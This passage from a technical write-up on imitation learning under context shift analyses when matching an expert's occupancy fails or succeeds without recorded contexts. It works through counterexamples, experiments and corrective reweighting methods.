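The problem is more serious if the mixes may differ. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that when the dynamics don't depend on the context, and there are at least as many contexts as actions, there are two policies that produce the same data under a suitable data mix. Each of these policies is optimal for one reward function but the worst possible policy for another.

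The case with two contexts, two actions and one state contains the main idea. Let π_1 take action a_1 in context x1 and a_2 in x2, and let π_2 do the opposite. Suppose that a fraction q of the recorded actions are a_1. There are two explanations:

- The expert followed π_1. Then a_1 occurs only in x1, so a fraction q of the recorded episodes came from x1.
- The expert followed π_2. Then a_1 occurs only in x2, so a fraction q of the recorded episodes came from x2.

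Both explanations fit the data perfectly. Let the reward r_1 be 1 for a_1 in x1 and for a_2 in x2, and 0 otherwise, and let r_2 = 1 − r_1. Under r_1, π_1 receives 1 in both contexts and π_2 receives 0. Under r_2, the values are reversed. The learner therefore can't tell whether π_1 is perfect and π_2 worthless, or the other way round.

Knowing the deployment mix does not help the learner, because this argument does not depend on it. More recordings do not help either, because they only make the estimate of q more precise. Knowing the data mix could help. If the learner knew that 70% of the recordings came from x1, and saw a_1 in 70% of them, it could conclude that a deterministic expert had followed π_1. If x1 and x2 were equally common in the data, it still could not tell which policy the expert had followed.

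For more than two actions, the proof pairs each context with an action to get one policy and shifts every action by one to get the other. The idea also applies to tasks with many states. Suppose two contexts, x1 and x2, have the same dynamics and starting states. A policy that acts in x1 as the expert acts in x2, and vice versa, has the expert's two occupancies with the contexts swapped. If the shares of the contexts are swapped too, the average occupancy still matches the expert's. When the dynamics differ between contexts, this swap generally leads to different states, which can distinguish the policy from the expert's.

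The theorem shows that such pairs exist, but many datasets are still useful. If every recorded action in a state is the same, then under the support condition the expert took that action in every context in which it reached the state. The data are ambiguous in states where the expert's actions varied with the context, which are often the states where the context mattered most.

Reweighting the recordings does not solve the problem by itself, because the correct weight for an episode is the density ratio of its context, and the context is missing from the data. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) points out that methods designed for covariate shift reweight the recorded situations but keep the expert's distribution of actions in each situation fixed. The example has only one state, so weighting states changes nothing. The distribution of actions in that state,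 q and 1 − q, itself depends on the data mix.

### Why a perfect match gives no protection

When rewards do not depend on the context, the total variation bound makes matching the expert safe. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* uses a version of this bound to derive a guarantee for adversarial imitation. If training reduces the divergence between the learner's occupancy and the expert's to ε, the learner's total discounted reward falls short of the expert's by at most a constant times √ε/(1 − γ), which is zero when the match is perfect.

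With contexts, the difference in value between two policies at deployment is

v(π_1) − v(π_2) = Σ_x ρ_o(x) · Σ_{s,a} r(s,a,x) · (d_1(s,a | x) − d_2(s,a | x)).

When a policy takes an action too often in context x1 and too rarely in x2, the two differences cancel if the action has the same reward in both contexts, but not if its reward depends on the context.

The opposite policies π_1 and π_2 show how large the error can be. If x1 and x2 each make up half of deployment, both policies take a_1 half of the time, so the distance between their averaged occupancies is zero. Yet under r_1 one earns 1 and the other earns 0, the largest gap possible with rewards between 0 and 1.

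A valid bound needs the joint distribution ρ_o(x) · d(s,a | x), which records how often each state and action occurs together with each context. By the same proof, the total variation distance between two policies' joint distributions limits the difference in their values. For π_1 and π_2 that distance is 1, so the bound correctly allows for a gap of 1. But a learner can't compute its distance to the expert if the expert data lacks contexts.

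A different measure of distance would not help either. Tennenholtz and colleagues list four that imitation methods can use, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence, total variation and the one in GAIL. All four reach their minimum when the two averaged occupancies are equal, whatever the policies do in each context.

### Matching in the three-state example

In the three-state example, a_B leads to B, which gives a reward in x1, and a_C leads to C, which gives a reward in x2. No policy can achieve a value higher than the expert's 0.9. Let q be the share of x1 in the data and p its share at deployment. The expert goes to B only in x1, so a fraction q of the recorded episodes go to B.

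A deterministic policy has four options in A: do what the expert does, do the opposite, always take a_B or always take a_C. We assume it repeats its first action in every later step, as the expert does. At deployment, the four policies go to B in a fraction p, 1 − p, 1 and 0 of the episodes, respectively. Each policy's total variation distance from the data is the difference between its fraction and q.

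| Share of x1 in data, q | Share of x1 at deployment, p | Expert | Opposite | Always a_B | Always a_C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

When both mixes are 0.7, only the expert's policy matches exactly, so the learner recovers it. The unequal mix helps because it links the more common action to the more common context. But this works only because the two mixes are equal. A learner that only assumed they were equal would wrongly reach the same conclusion if the recordings came from an expert with the opposite policy and a data mix of 0.3.

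When both mixes are 0.5, the expert and its opposite match equally well. The expert's policy has a value of 0.9 and the opposite policy 0, so picking one at random for each episode gives 0.45 on average.

With data at 0.7 and deployment at 0.3, the only exact match is the opposite policy, which earns zero reward. The expert's policy is only the third closest of the four, behind the policy that always takes a_B. The hedging guarantee does not help, because the ambiguity set no longer contains an optimal policy. When α is zero, the guarantee is only the value of the worst policy in that set.

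The row with deployment at 0.6 has no exact match, but the closest policy is still the expert's. With q at 0.7, the expert's policy is closest for any p between 0.5 and 1, and the opposite policy is closest for any p between 0 and 0.5. A learner that picks the closest deterministic policy therefore goes from losing nothing to losing everything when x2 becomes more common than x1. Good results under a small shift would not help predict this failure.

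A closer match does not imply a better policy either. The remaining distance is 0.1 at p = 0.6, where the learner finds the best policy, but zero at p = 0.3, where it finds the worst.

### Policies that act at random

Imitation methods such as GAIL train policies that can choose actions at random, which allows many more exact matches. Suppose the learner takes a_B in state A with probability u in context x1 and probability w in x2. To match the data exactly, it must go to B in a fraction q of episodes:

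p·u + (1 − p)·w = q.

It earns rewards when it goes to B in x1 or to C in x2. As a share of the attainable reward, it therefore earns

p·u + (1 − p)·(1 − w) = 2·p·u + 1 − p − q,

where the second form follows from the matching condition.

With q = 0.7 and p = 0.3, this is 0.6·u. Since u can be anything from 0 to 1, policies that match the data exactly get between 0 and 60% of the attainable reward. They can't get more because they go to B in 70% of episodes, but B gives a reward in only 30%, so they go to the wrong state in at least 40% of episodes.

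At p = 0.6 the share is 1.2·u − 0.3. Since w can't exceed 1, u must be at least 0.5, so policies that match the data exactly earn between 30% and 90%. A shift of ten percentage points is enough to rule out a perfect score for them.

| Share of x1 in data | Share of x1 at deployment | Closest deterministic policy earns | Exact matchers earn | Exact matcher that ignores the context earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
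| 70% | 70% | 100% | 40% to 100% | 58% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 or 100% | 0 to 100% | 50% |
| 70% | 60% | 100% | 30% to 90% | 54% |
| 70% | 30% | 0 | 0 to 60% | 42% |

The last column is for a policy that takes a_B with probability q in both contexts. It always matches the data exactly. Behavioural cloning would produce this policy. The term in GAIL that rewards randomness also favours it, because its actions are the most random on average of all the policies that match the data exactly.

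In the first row, the mixes are the same, but a randomised learner can match the data perfectly and earn only 40%. The learner's success in the deterministic case therefore depended on assuming that the policy never acts at random, which would be wrong for an expert that sometimes does.

### When the shift is limited

A learner may know that the two mixes of contexts are similar without knowing the data mix exactly. Tennenholtz and colleagues bound the difference with a number Γ ≥ 1. They assume that each context's odds at deployment (its probability divided by the probability of all the others) are between 1/Γ and Γ times its odds in the data. They then prove that no entry of the expert's averaged occupancy changes by more than Γ − 1 between the two mixes. If the expert's policy is deterministic, a learner that accepts every deterministic policy matching the data to within Γ − 1 will therefore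 accept the expert's.

In the three-state example with data at 0.7, a deployment mix of 0.65 requires a Γ of about 1.26. The tolerance is then 0.26, and only the expert's policy qualifies out of the four. At a mix of 0.6, Γ is about 1.56 and the tolerance is 0.56, so the opposite policy and the one that always takes a_B also qualify. At a mix of 0.3, the tolerance is about 4.4, and every policy qualifies because no occupancy can exceed 1.

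The bound is looser than necessary for this example. At a deployment mix of 0.6, the expert's largest entry changes by only 0.09. A learner who knew that the share of x1 had changed by at most ten percentage points could use 0.09 as the tolerance and rule out every policy except the expert's. Knowing a limit on the shift can therefore make the data useful again, provided the limit is fairly tight.

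### A simulated recommender system

Tennenholtz and colleagues tested imitation without rewards in RecSim, Google's simulator for recommender systems. *Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the simulator has separate models for generating users, generating documents, and determining how a user responds to the documents offered. In this experiment, each recommendation was a slate of 10 documents, and each user had 20 features, which formed the context. An optimal policy that saw these features produced 100 expert trajectories. The learner received the trajectories without the features, but it could see the features of the users it served itself.

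Each feature was a number between 0 and 1 drawn from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions over that range. In the expert data, feature i, numbered from 0 to 19, followed Beta(α_i, 4) with

α_i = 1.5 + 8.5·i/19.

The average value therefore rose from about 0.27 for the first feature to 0.71 for the last. At deployment, feature i followed Beta(α_i′, 4), where

α_i′ = (1 − β)·α_i + β·α_{19−i}.

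β sets the strength of the shift. At β = 0, the deployment mix equals the data mix. At β = 0.5, all 20 features have the same distribution. At β = 1, the order is reversed, so the first feature has the highest average and the last has the lowest. Each of these distributions covers the whole range from 0 to 1, so the support condition holds throughout.

Without a shift, the learner achieved an optimal score, averaged over five runs. The score fell as β increased, and at β = 1 the learner ended up with what Tennenholtz and colleagues call a catastrophic policy, one with the lowest possible value. The learner's objective still indicated that it had imitated the expert successfully, so someone monitoring only that objective would have had no reason to stop it.

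The result at β = 0 is better than the theory guarantees, since the ambiguity set can contain bad policies even without a shift. The unequal averages of the features may have helped, as in the three-state example, where the expert can be identified with a mix of 0.7 but not with a mix of 0.5.

The reversal at β = 1 closely resembles the exchange of contexts in the proof. A policy could treat each user as the expert would treat someone with the same 20 numbers in reverse order. At β = 1, those reversed users have the same distribution as the users in the expert data. If users' responses did not depend on their features, this policy would reproduce the expert's averaged occupancy exactly while giving most people the wrong recommendations. In RecSim the responses do depend on the features, so the match need not be exact.

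These mixes are artificial. RecSim originally drew the features from a uniform distribution, and Tennenholtz and colleagues chose the Beta distributions to study severe shifts. They stress that neither choice is necessarily realistic. *Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* also criticises the simulator's user and document models as too simple, and says accurate simulated users are hard to generate without enough real data. A real service might gain younger users or expand into a new country, but the distributions of 20 features are unlikely to swap in this way. The experiment is therefore little evidence of how often an ordinary change of audience would cause such a failure.

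## Contexts that change the dynamics but not the reward

The opposite policies in the previous section could be so harmful because the same action was right in one context and wrong in another. Many contexts instead change the dynamics but not the reward. For example, a locked door changes which route a delivery robot can take, but the robot still has to reach the same room.

As before, the context is missing only from the recordings, and the learner receives no rewards. Tennenholtz and colleagues state that if the reward does not depend on the context and the support condition holds, every deterministic policy that matches the expert's averaged occupancy is optimal at deployment, however much the two mixes of contexts differ.

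Their proof establishes the weaker result that a matching policy earns exactly the same reward at deployment as the expert earned in the recordings, which can be well below the best possible.

### The proof step by step

In the October 2021 version of the paper, the argument runs as follows:

1. Let π_0 be a member of the ambiguity set, so d_π0(s,a; ρ_o) = d_πE(s,a; ρ_e) for every state and action.
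2. Because the reward ignores the context, the value of π_0 at deployment is Σ_{s,a} r(s,a) · d_π0(s,a; ρ_o).
3. By step 1, this equals Σ_{s,a} r(s,a) · d_πE(s,a; ρ_e), which is the expert's value under the data mix.
4. The expert acts optimally in every recorded context, so no policy has a higher value under the data mix.
5. Therefore π_0 is optimal under the data mix.
6. Under the support condition, a policy that is optimal under the data mix is also optimal under the deployment mix. So π_0 is optimal at deployment.

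The error is in step 5. Steps 1 to 4 are correct, and so is the general result that step 6 relies on. The first four steps calculate the value of π_0 under the deployment mix and show that it equals the highest value achievable under the data mix. Step 5 requires π_0 to achieve that value under the data mix, but the proof doesn't establish this.

### A matching policy that misses the goal

An example shows that the gap matters. Suppose a robot works in three buildings, the contexts x1, x1′ and x2. Action a takes it down a corridor and action b takes it to a waiting area. In x1 and x1′ the corridor is open and leads to the goal. In x2 the corridor is locked, so both actions end in the waiting area, and the expert chooses b. The robot stays wherever its first action takes it. In every building, it earns a reward of 1 for each step at the goal and nothing elsewhere.

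| Building | Share of data | Share of deployment | Expert | Matching policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 (open) | 15% | 30% | a, reaches goal | a, reaches goal |
| x1′ (open) | 15% | 40% | a, reaches goal | b, misses goal |
| x2 (locked) | 70% | 30% | b, misses goal | b, misses goal |

In the recordings, the expert plays a and reaches the goal in 30% of episodes. A policy that plays a only in x1 also reaches the goal in 30% of episodes at deployment, because x1 makes up 30% of episodes there. With γ = 0.9, both have an occupancy of 0.27 at the goal and 0.63 in the waiting area, and their occupancies at the start are also equal. Although this policy matches the expert's occupancies exactly, its value is only 0.27. The best policy would reach the goal in 70% of episodes and have a value of 0.63.

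Under the data mix, the matching policy would reach the goal in only 15% of episodes, half as often as the expert, so step 5 is false here. No other deterministic policy matches the data exactly, so the ambiguity set contains only this policy, which isn't optimal.

The recordings contain enough information to find the best policy, provided the learner knows that the reward does not depend on the building and that the expert acts optimally in each one. In some recorded episodes, the expert takes action a and reaches the goal, which is possible only in an open building. So a is optimal in at least one of the open buildings, and since the other has the same dynamics and reward, a is optimal there too. No recorded episode has action a ending in the waiting area, so the expert must have played b in x2. Occupancy matching does not use this information because it compares only averages over buildings.

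### What an exact match guarantees

Write v*_x for the highest value any policy can achieve in context x. The best value at deployment is then the average of v*_x under ρ_o, while an exact matcher earns the average under ρ_e. The difference is

loss = Σ_x (ρ_o(x) − ρ_e(x)) · v*_x.

In the example, v*_x is 0.9 in the two open buildings and 0 in the locked one, so the loss is (0.15 + 0.25) · 0.9 = 0.36.

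The theorem becomes correct if the optimal value is also the same in every context. The average optimal value is then equal under any two mixes of contexts, so every exact match is optimal. For a particular pair of mixes, it is enough that the two averages are equal. The contexts may still require completely different actions.

Without that condition, matching can hold the learner back if the expert worked in harder conditions than the learner will meet. In the example, the recordings contain so many failures that the learner has to miss the goal in a building where it could reach it in order to match them. When the data mix is easier instead, no exact match exists, because no policy can earn more than the optimum. If the two mixes in the table are swapped, the policy closest to the data in total variation still reaches the goal in every open building.

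If rewards are never negative, the density ratio limits the loss. Suppose no context is more than C times as common at deployment as in the data. The best value at deployment is then at most C times what the expert earned in the recordings, so an exact matcher gets at least 1/C of the best value. In the example, C is 0.4/0.15, or about 2.7, which guarantees 37.5% of the best value, and the matching policy gets 43%.

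This is far better than when rewards depend on the context, where a learner that matched the expert data perfectly could earn nothing while the expert earned the maximum. The guarantee also covers stochastic policies, because steps 1 to 3 don't rely on π_0 being deterministic. If the match is approximate, the total variation bound limits the difference between the learner's value at deployment and the expert's recorded value.

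### The four-rooms experiment

Tennenholtz and colleagues tested the theorem in a 15 by 15 grid divided into four rooms. The agent moves left, right, up or down unless an obstacle blocks it. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, reaching the mine gives −1, and either ends the episode. The state is the agent's position, and the context is the positions of the goal and the mine and the layout of the walls.

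The expert saw the full context during training, but the recorded expert data left out the wall information. The learner could see the walls at deployment. One set of runs used the default distribution of walls and another used a shifted one, while the distributions of goals and mines stayed the same. Averaged over five runs, the learner did about equally well with and without the shift.

The learner needs to know where the walls are to plan a route, but Tennenholtz and colleagues explain that it sees them when it acts, so it doesn't need them in the recordings.

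The task also nearly satisfies the extra condition. If a layout leaves some route to the goal, a good expert finds it, avoids the mine and collects a reward of 1, so without discounting the optimal value is the same for every such layout. Discounting lowers the optimal value as the route gets longer, so the condition then requires the expert's average discounted reward to be about the same under both distributions of walls. A random rearrangement of walls may well achieve this.

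So the result is consistent with both the original theorem and the corrected version. A harder test would include layouts that seal off the goal, and make them more common in the recordings than at deployment. The context also includes the positions of the goal and the mine, which affect the reward, so the theorem applies directly only when those positions are fixed and the walls vary.

### Dynamics that the expert never encountered

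Steps 1 to 3 don't use the support condition either. If a learner in entirely new dynamics matches the expert's occupancy, it still earns the same reward as the expert. But those dynamics may not allow an exact match.

*Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studies this case with an expert and a learner whose environments have the same reward but different transition probabilities, as when one car's driver provides the data for another car. The learner matches only how often the expert visits each state. Copying the expert's actions would make little sense, because reaching the same place may take different actions in the two cars.

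Substituting the expert's state frequencies and the learner's transition probabilities into the flow constraint gives linear equations in the action probabilities π(a | s). The learner can match the expert's state frequencies exactly when these equations have a solution made up of valid probabilities. Viano and colleagues give a condition on the rank of the system under which a solution exists, but its values may not be valid probabilities. For example, if an action took the expert to the goal 70% of the time but takes the learner there only 50% of the time, and the alternative never leads there, the solution gives the action a probability of 1.4.

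They also bound the cost of the mismatch. Let D be the largest difference between the two environments' next-state probabilities for any state and action, measured as a sum of absolute differences. With rewards between 0 and 1 and values scaled to the same range, the learner does worse than one trained on demonstrations from its own environment by at most

γ/(1 − γ) · D.

They show that the bound is tight, meaning that some pairs of environments reach it. With γ = 0.9, the bound is 9·D, which exceeds 1 and is therefore uninformative once D is above about 0.11. D is already 0.2 if a single action succeeds 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other.

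### Rewards that depend slightly on the context

A reward may depend on the context only a little. Most of the reward for dressing a patient might come from getting the sleeve on, with a small part for the patient's preferred speed. Tennenholtz and colleagues describe this with a reward r_0(s,a) that ignores the context and a number ε(x) that limits how far the true reward in context x can differ from it. They then state that a member of the ambiguity set falls short of the optimal value by at most

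E_{x∼ρ_o}[ε(x)] + E_{x∼ρ_e}[ε(x)].

The first term covers the error from replacing r with r_0 for the learner at deployment, and the second covers the same error for the expert in the data. If ε is 0.05 for every patient, the sum is 0.1. If ε is 0.1 for patients with a tremor and zero for everyone else, and tremor patients make up 20% of patients at deployment and 70% of those in the data, the sum is 0.02 + 0.07 = 0.09.

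The proof uses the same argument as that of the first theorem and has the same gap. It uses the expert's value under the data mix, but the statement concerns the value at deployment. The three buildings are again a counterexample. The reward there does not depend on the context, so ε is zero, but the loss is 0.36. Adding the difference between the optimal values under the two mixes corrects the bound. If that difference is zero, the original statement holds.

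### How far a limited shift helps

The odds-ratio limit Γ from the previous section, with its tolerance of Γ − 1, applies whether the context affects the rewards, the dynamics or both. When Γ is 2 or more, every policy is within the tolerance. For two equally common contexts, Γ = 2 corresponds to one context's share rising from 50% to 67%.

The proof suggests a better rule. Rearranging the limit on the odds gives

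ρ_o(x)/ρ_e(x) − 1 ≤ (Γ − 1) · (1 − ρ_o(x)).

Tennenholtz and colleagues multiply both sides by the expert's occupancy in context x and average over the data mix. They then replace the occupancy by 1, the largest value it could have. But the learner knows the averaged occupancy from the recordings, so it can keep that factor. With a similar argument for the lower limit, this gives

(1/Γ) · d_πE(s,a; ρ_e) ≤ d_πE(s,a; ρ_o) ≤ Γ · d_πE(s,a; ρ_e).

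In the three-state example with 70% of the data and 60% of deployment from x1, Γ is about 1.56. The recorded occupancies are 0.63 for B and 0.27 for C, so the expert's occupancies at deployment must be at least 0.40 for B and 0.17 for C. The opposite policy's occupancy of 0.36 in B is too low, and each of the two constant policies, which always take the same action, never visits one of these states. Only the expert's policy passes, whereas a tolerance of Γ − 1 allowed three of the four policies. If x1 falls to 30% of deployment, Γ is about 5.4. The new rule then still excludes the two constant policies but can't distinguish the expert's policy from its opposite.

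Either rule requires someone to choose Γ. The idea comes from causal inference, where researchers more often limit a different quantity. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) uses Tan's 2006 model, which limits how much a hidden variable can change the odds that a person receives a treatment. Policymakers choose the limit according to how strong they believe the hidden influence is.

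Such limits can quickly become useless when the hidden variable affects a series of decisions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes applications to sepsis treatment and a trial with autistic children. When hidden information could affect only one decision, the comparison between policies remained valid for Γ above five. When it could affect every decision, the bounds stopped being informative near Γ = 1.5. A factor of 1.5 at each of ten decisions can compound to about 58. A shift in the mix of contexts doesn't compound, because the environment draws the context only once per episode.

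### Recovering the context from a trajectory

When dynamics differ between contexts, the recordings also contain evidence of the context. If a robot arm meets sudden jerks throughout an episode, the patient probably had a tremor. A learner that has practised in the deployment environment has learned how each context affects the dynamics, so it can infer which context best explains a recorded trajectory τ. If it can recover the missing contexts reliably, it can clone the expert's behaviour in each one, and a different mix of contexts in deployment no longer changes the behaviour it should imitate.

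By Bayes' rule, the probability of context x given the trajectory is proportional to

ρ_e(x) · P(s_0 | x) · Π_t P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t, x) · π_E(a_t | s_t, x).

The learner knows the starting and transition probabilities, but not the data mix ρ_e or the expert's policy π_E. Tennenholtz and colleagues deal with the unknown policy by requiring that the trajectory identify the context under every policy the learner still considers possible, which it can check at deployment. For the unknown mix they use Γ. They argue that if the deployment mix gives x a probability of at least

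(1 − δ) · (ρ_o(x) + Γ · (1 − ρ_o(x))),

or of 1 if that number is larger, then the data mix gives x a probability of at least 1 − δ. The last line of their derivation divides by the overall probability of the trajectory under the deployment mix, although the line before it has the data mix, and the two usually differ.

Working with odds avoids the problem. Changing from one mix to the other multiplies the weight of each context by a factor between 1/Γ and Γ, so the odds of x against all the other contexts together can fall by a factor of at most Γ². Suppose a trajectory makes the learner 99% sure of the context under the deployment mix, or odds of 99 to 1. With Γ = 1.5, the odds under the data mix are at least 44 to 1, so the learner can still be almost 98% sure. With Γ = 3, it can be about 92% sure. A learner with strong evidence from the trajectory can therefore stay confident under a shift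 that would make the Γ − 1 tolerance useless.

A learner can group trajectories by their dynamics without knowing those dynamics in advance. In *Learning Mixtures of Markov Chains and MDPs*, Kausik, Tan and Tewari (2022) estimate from each trajectory how likely each next state is, then group trajectories with similar estimates. They prove that, with enough sufficiently long trajectories, this method recovers every group exactly. The required length is proportional to the mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps after which the starting point no longer matters.

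The test used 1,000 trajectories from an 8 by 8 grid with two contexts, one of which tended to push the agent towards worse squares. The method assigned 96.6% of trajectories to the right context on average, compared with 73.2% for a standard algorithm that started from random guesses. The error of the grouping step fell sharply once trajectories reached 60 to 70 steps, with a mixing time of about 25. The method doesn't label the groups, but a learner that has practised in each context could work out which group belongs to which context.

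Sorting trajectories by their dynamics requires longer trajectories when the dynamics differ less in the states visited. Lee, Jedra and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Clustering in Mixture of Markov Chains*, prove a lower bound on the length needed for processes without actions. They measure the difference in dynamics by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between next-state distributions, giving more weight to states the process visits often. For every trajectory to be sorted correctly, trajectory length times this divergence must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of trajectories.

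For example, suppose a move succeeds 90% of the time in the true context and 80% in another. The divergence is about 0.037, so the expected log-likelihood ratio reaches ln 100, or odds of 100 to 1, after about 125 such moves. If only one step in ten is such a move, that takes about 1,250 steps. Short recordings may therefore contain too little evidence to identify the context, even when it matters a great deal.

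The expert's skill can also hide the difference between contexts. Kausik and colleagues require each pair of contexts to have some state and action that occur reasonably often in both but lead to different results. The three buildings don't meet this requirement. The corridor distinguishes x2 from the open buildings, but the expert never tries it in x2. The waiting area can be reached in the same way in all three buildings, so an episode that ends there is equally likely under the dynamics of each.

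## What a reward signal adds

Rewards can resolve ambiguities in the recordings. In the three-state example with both mixes at 50%, the expert's policy and its opposite produce identical data, so a learner without rewards can only guess between them. A learner with rewards can tell them apart after going to B once in context x1 and seeing that this is rewarded.

The rest of the setting stays the same, and only the recordings lack the context. With enough practice at deployment, the learner could ignore the expert data and find the best policy by reinforcement learning alone. The data are useful because rewards are often rare. A dressing robot that earns a reward only when the sleeve is on may need very many attempts to earn its first one, and recordings of successful dressing could shorten the search.

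### Reward minus a penalty for differing from the expert

A natural objective is to maximise

v(π) − λ · D( d_π(s,a; ρ_o) ‖ d_πE(s,a; ρ_e) ),

where D is a divergence between the learner's averaged occupancy and the expert's, and λ > 0 sets how much the difference counts. Jing, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Soft Expert Guidance*, describe earlier methods that take this form.

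If the two mixes of contexts are the same, the penalty does no harm, because the expert's policy earns the highest possible reward and has a divergence of zero. No policy can score higher, and any policy that scores as high must also earn the highest reward. If the mixes differ, the penalty lowers the score of the expert's policy, and a worse policy may score higher.

Take the three-state example with x1 making up 70% of the data and 30% of deployment, and let D be total variation. As before, the learner takes a_B in state A with probability u in x1 and w in x2, and then repeats that action. It goes to B in a fraction 0.3·u + 0.7·w of episodes, so its objective is

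γ · (0.3·u + 0.7·(1 − w)) − λ · |0.3·u + 0.7·w − 0.7|.

The best policy always has u = 1, meaning that it goes to B whenever the reward is there. The expert's policy also has w = 0, so it goes to B in only 30% of episodes and incurs a penalty of 0.4·λ. Raising w by δ lowers the reward by 0.7·γ·δ and the penalty by 0.7·λ·δ, until visits to B reach 70% at w = 4/7. The expert's policy is therefore optimal if λ is below γ. If λ is above γ, the best policy always takes a_B in x1 and takes it with probability 4/7 in x2. This policy earns 0.3 + 0.7 · 3/7 = 60% of the attainable reward, the most that any policy with exactly 70% of visits to B can earn.

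The threshold depends on the divergence. Tennenholtz and colleagues used the χ² divergence in their experiments because it worked best. This divergence sums the squared differences between the two occupancies, each divided by the expert's occupancy. In the example with γ = 0.9, it starts to change the optimal policy at a λ of about 0.24, and the change is gradual.

| λ | Share of attainable reward, total variation | Share of attainable reward, χ² |
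|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 79% |
| 1 | 60% | 69% |
| 5 | 60% | 62% |

A small enough λ avoids the bias in this example, but it also weakens the guidance from the data. The learner can't calculate the threshold for λ in advance, because that requires knowing the rewards and the shift.

The bias can also occur when the reward doesn't depend on the context. In the three-building example, using total variation and λ greater than γ, the policy that maximises the objective reaches the goal in 30% of episodes, although 70% is possible.

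### Guidance that fades

Jing and colleagues proved that when the expert performs poorly, the penalised objective can lead to a policy that isn't optimal for the original task. With context shift, this can happen even with a perfect expert, because its recorded occupancy may not match that of any optimal policy at deployment.

They replace the penalty with a constraint. The learner maximises reward alone, but its occupancy must stay within a distance d of the expert's, and d grows by a fixed percentage after each update. In the three-state example, the best policy within distance d earns a fraction 0.6 + d of the attainable reward until d reaches 0.4, when the constraint first allows the expert's policy. If d starts at 0.1 and grows by 5% per update, this takes 29 updates. Until then, the data still bias the learner towards the wrong mix of states, but afterwards they no longer limit its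 reward.

*Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) also argues, for language models, that imitation should fade during training. In a replication of an earlier method, the share of expert trajectories fell to about 2% while test performance kept rising. This fits the argument but doesn't show that performance rose because imitation faded.

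Expert data can also provide a prior that the learner then corrects using rewards. *Sequential Decision Making with Expert Demonstrations under Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2024) does this for a learner that can't see the context. It estimates a prior over contexts from the expert data, and the learner then repeatedly draws a context from its current beliefs and acts as if that context were the true one. In the earlier task of choosing repeatedly between a and b, a prior that gives x1 a probability of 70% instead of the true 30% makes the first choice wrong 58% of the time, compared with 42% under the correct prior. The first reward reveals the context, so the shift reduces total reward by an average of only 0.16 per episode.

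A reward bonus of the form γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s) avoids the bias altogether, where Φ is any bounded function of the state and s′ is the next state. Over an episode, the discounted bonuses add up to −Φ(s_0), which no policy can change, so a bonus learned from the wrong mix can slow learning but can't change the optimal policy. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) and *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) study how to design bonuses from recordings in which the demonstrator acted on information the learner lacks.

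### Choosing the mix along with the policy

Tennenholtz and colleagues keep the penalty but change what the learner is compared with. Their corrected objective is to maximise

v(π) − λ · min over ρ_s of D( d_π(s,a; ρ_o) ‖ d_πE(s,a; ρ_s) ).

The learner still has to behave like the expert, but it may choose the mix of contexts ρ_s used to compute the expert's occupancy. Under the support condition, ρ_s can equal the deployment mix. The expert's policy then has zero penalty and earns the highest possible reward. As in the case without a shift, every policy that maximises the objective is therefore optimal for any λ.

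The correction also removes some of the guidance. In the three-state example, if a learner goes to B in any given fraction of episodes, it can choose a ρ_s that gives x1 the same share. The penalty is then zero for the expert's policy, its opposite and every policy in between, so the learner must find out from rewards alone which action suits which context.

The remaining penalty is for behaviour that the expert doesn't show in any context. Suppose state A had 18 more actions, each leading to a state that never gives a reward. The expert never takes these actions, so every mix penalises them. A learner that chose at random among all 20 actions would earn a reward in one episode in 20, but one that kept to the two recorded actions would earn a reward in half of its episodes.

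The penalty in the corrected objective doesn't use all the information in the data. For example, once rewards show that a_B is right in x1 and a_C is wrong there, a learner that knows the expert was optimal can infer that the recorded episodes ending in C came from x2. It then knows what to do in x2 without trying it.

### Reweighting whole trajectories

The learner can't compute the expert's occupancy under a new mix directly, because the recordings don't show which context each trajectory came from. But a change of mix only changes how often each trajectory occurs. Tennenholtz and colleagues therefore give each of the n recorded trajectories a weight w_i, with the weights adding up to one, and estimate the expert's occupancy as

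Σ_i w_i · (1 − γ) · Σ_t γ^t · 1{ (s_t, a_t) in trajectory i equals (s, a) }.

The last factor is 1 if trajectory i is in state s and takes action a at time t, and 0 otherwise. They prove that, under the support condition, some choice of weights makes this estimate approach the expert's occupancy under the desired mix as n grows.

Suppose 70 of 100 recorded trajectories go to B and 30 go to C. To represent a mix with 30% in x1, each trajectory to B needs a weight of 0.3/70, or about 0.0043, and each to C needs 0.7/30, or about 0.023. These weights are the density ratios of the contexts, divided by 100. The learner can find them without knowing which context is which, by looking for the weights that bring the expert's occupancy closest to its own.

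Weighting whole trajectories preserves the link between the states the expert visited and the actions it took in them. If the learner could weight each state and action separately, it could make the data resemble any behaviour that used recorded actions in recorded states. Weighting trajectories can still do more than change the mix, because it can favour trajectories in which the expert was lucky. This can lower the penalty for some other policies, but it can't penalize the optimal policy.

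Tennenholtz and colleagues call the method corrective trajectory sampling. Their practical algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy at deployment and record its states and actions.
2. Draw many sets of weights uniformly at random from all those that add up to one.
3. For each set, train a neural network g to measure the divergence between the learner's data and the weighted expert data. With the χ² divergence, the ideal g(s,a) is the learner's occupancy divided by the expert's, so it is large where the learner spends too much time.
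4. Keep the weights with the smallest divergence, together with their network.
5. Update the policy by reinforcement learning, with r(s,a,x) − λ·g(s,a) as the reward.

Step 4 of the full pseudocode contains a slip. It selects the network with the smallest training loss, but the loss is the negative of the estimated divergence, so this selects the network with the largest estimated divergence.

### How far random weights can move the mix

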